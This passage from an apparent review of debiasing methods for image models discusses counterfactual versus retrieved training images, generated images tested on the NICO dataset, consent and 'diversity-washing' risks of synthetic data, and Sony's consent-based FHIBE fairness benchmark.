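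Geng and colleagues' result is a serious but inconclusive challenge to counterfactual fine-tuning. Their tasks involved recognising objects, not reducing demographic bias. Retrieval can find photographs of male nurses, but it can't supply the same scene with a woman in it. If CLIP retrieves the photographs, its bias could also affect which ones it finds. The Harvard and Adobe experiment lacked a balanced-photograph control, which would show whether Geng and colleagues' result applies to reducing demographic bias.

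The method of generating the images also matters. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, tried to improve recognition of objects in unusual settings. They note that inpainting can make a scene implausible, for example by removing a skier but leaving the skis floating. They instead fine-tuned the generator on individual photographs so it could rearrange the scene while keeping the original look.

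Liang and colleagues tested this on NICO, a set of photographs of objects in different settings. Worst-group accuracy was 35.0% with ordinary training and 33.5% after adding 229,000 images generated from plain text prompts. The best method that used only the original photographs reached 43.3%, while training with their images reached 49.2%. Another method, which used the classifier's uncertainty to guide the generator, did equally well. Generated images can therefore do better than reweighting or resampling the photographs a developer already has, but the study did not compare them with newly retrieved photographs.

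### Consent and photographs that people agreed to

The image generator learned from web photographs, and most of the people in them never agreed to this use. A developer can produce thousands of synthetic images of an under-represented group without photographing anyone, but those images still depend on the web photographs. Pinpoint depends on such photographs more directly, because it edits them.

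Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, warn that synthetic data can enable diversity-washing and get around consent rules. In diversity-washing, a dataset looks diverse although no one from the groups it depicts helped make it. People in those groups have no say in how the images portray them or what the system is for, and a developer may use the apparent diversity to defend a product that works badly for them. Consent rules are weakened because even if a person withdraws a photograph, its influence on a generator is hard to remove.

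The objection is strongest when a developer uses synthetic faces as evidence that a system is fair, because tests on synthetic faces can understate bias. It is weaker when a developer trains on synthetic faces and then tests the model on photographs of people who agreed to take part.

Sony AI released a dataset for such tests, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in November 2025. It contains about 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from more than 80 countries. Sony paid the participants, obtained their consent and lets them withdraw their images. Participants also reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and other details, whereas the labels in FairFace depend only on how strangers judged the faces.

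The three CLIP experiments predate FHIBE, so none of them used it. Researchers could use FHIBE to test whether the gains from those experiments hold on photographs with self-reported labels. Many of its images show the whole body, so the tests could cover more than cropped faces. FHIBE would be less useful as a replacement for counterfactual training images, because it has about a tenth as many images as FairFace and doesn't show different people in otherwise identical scenes.
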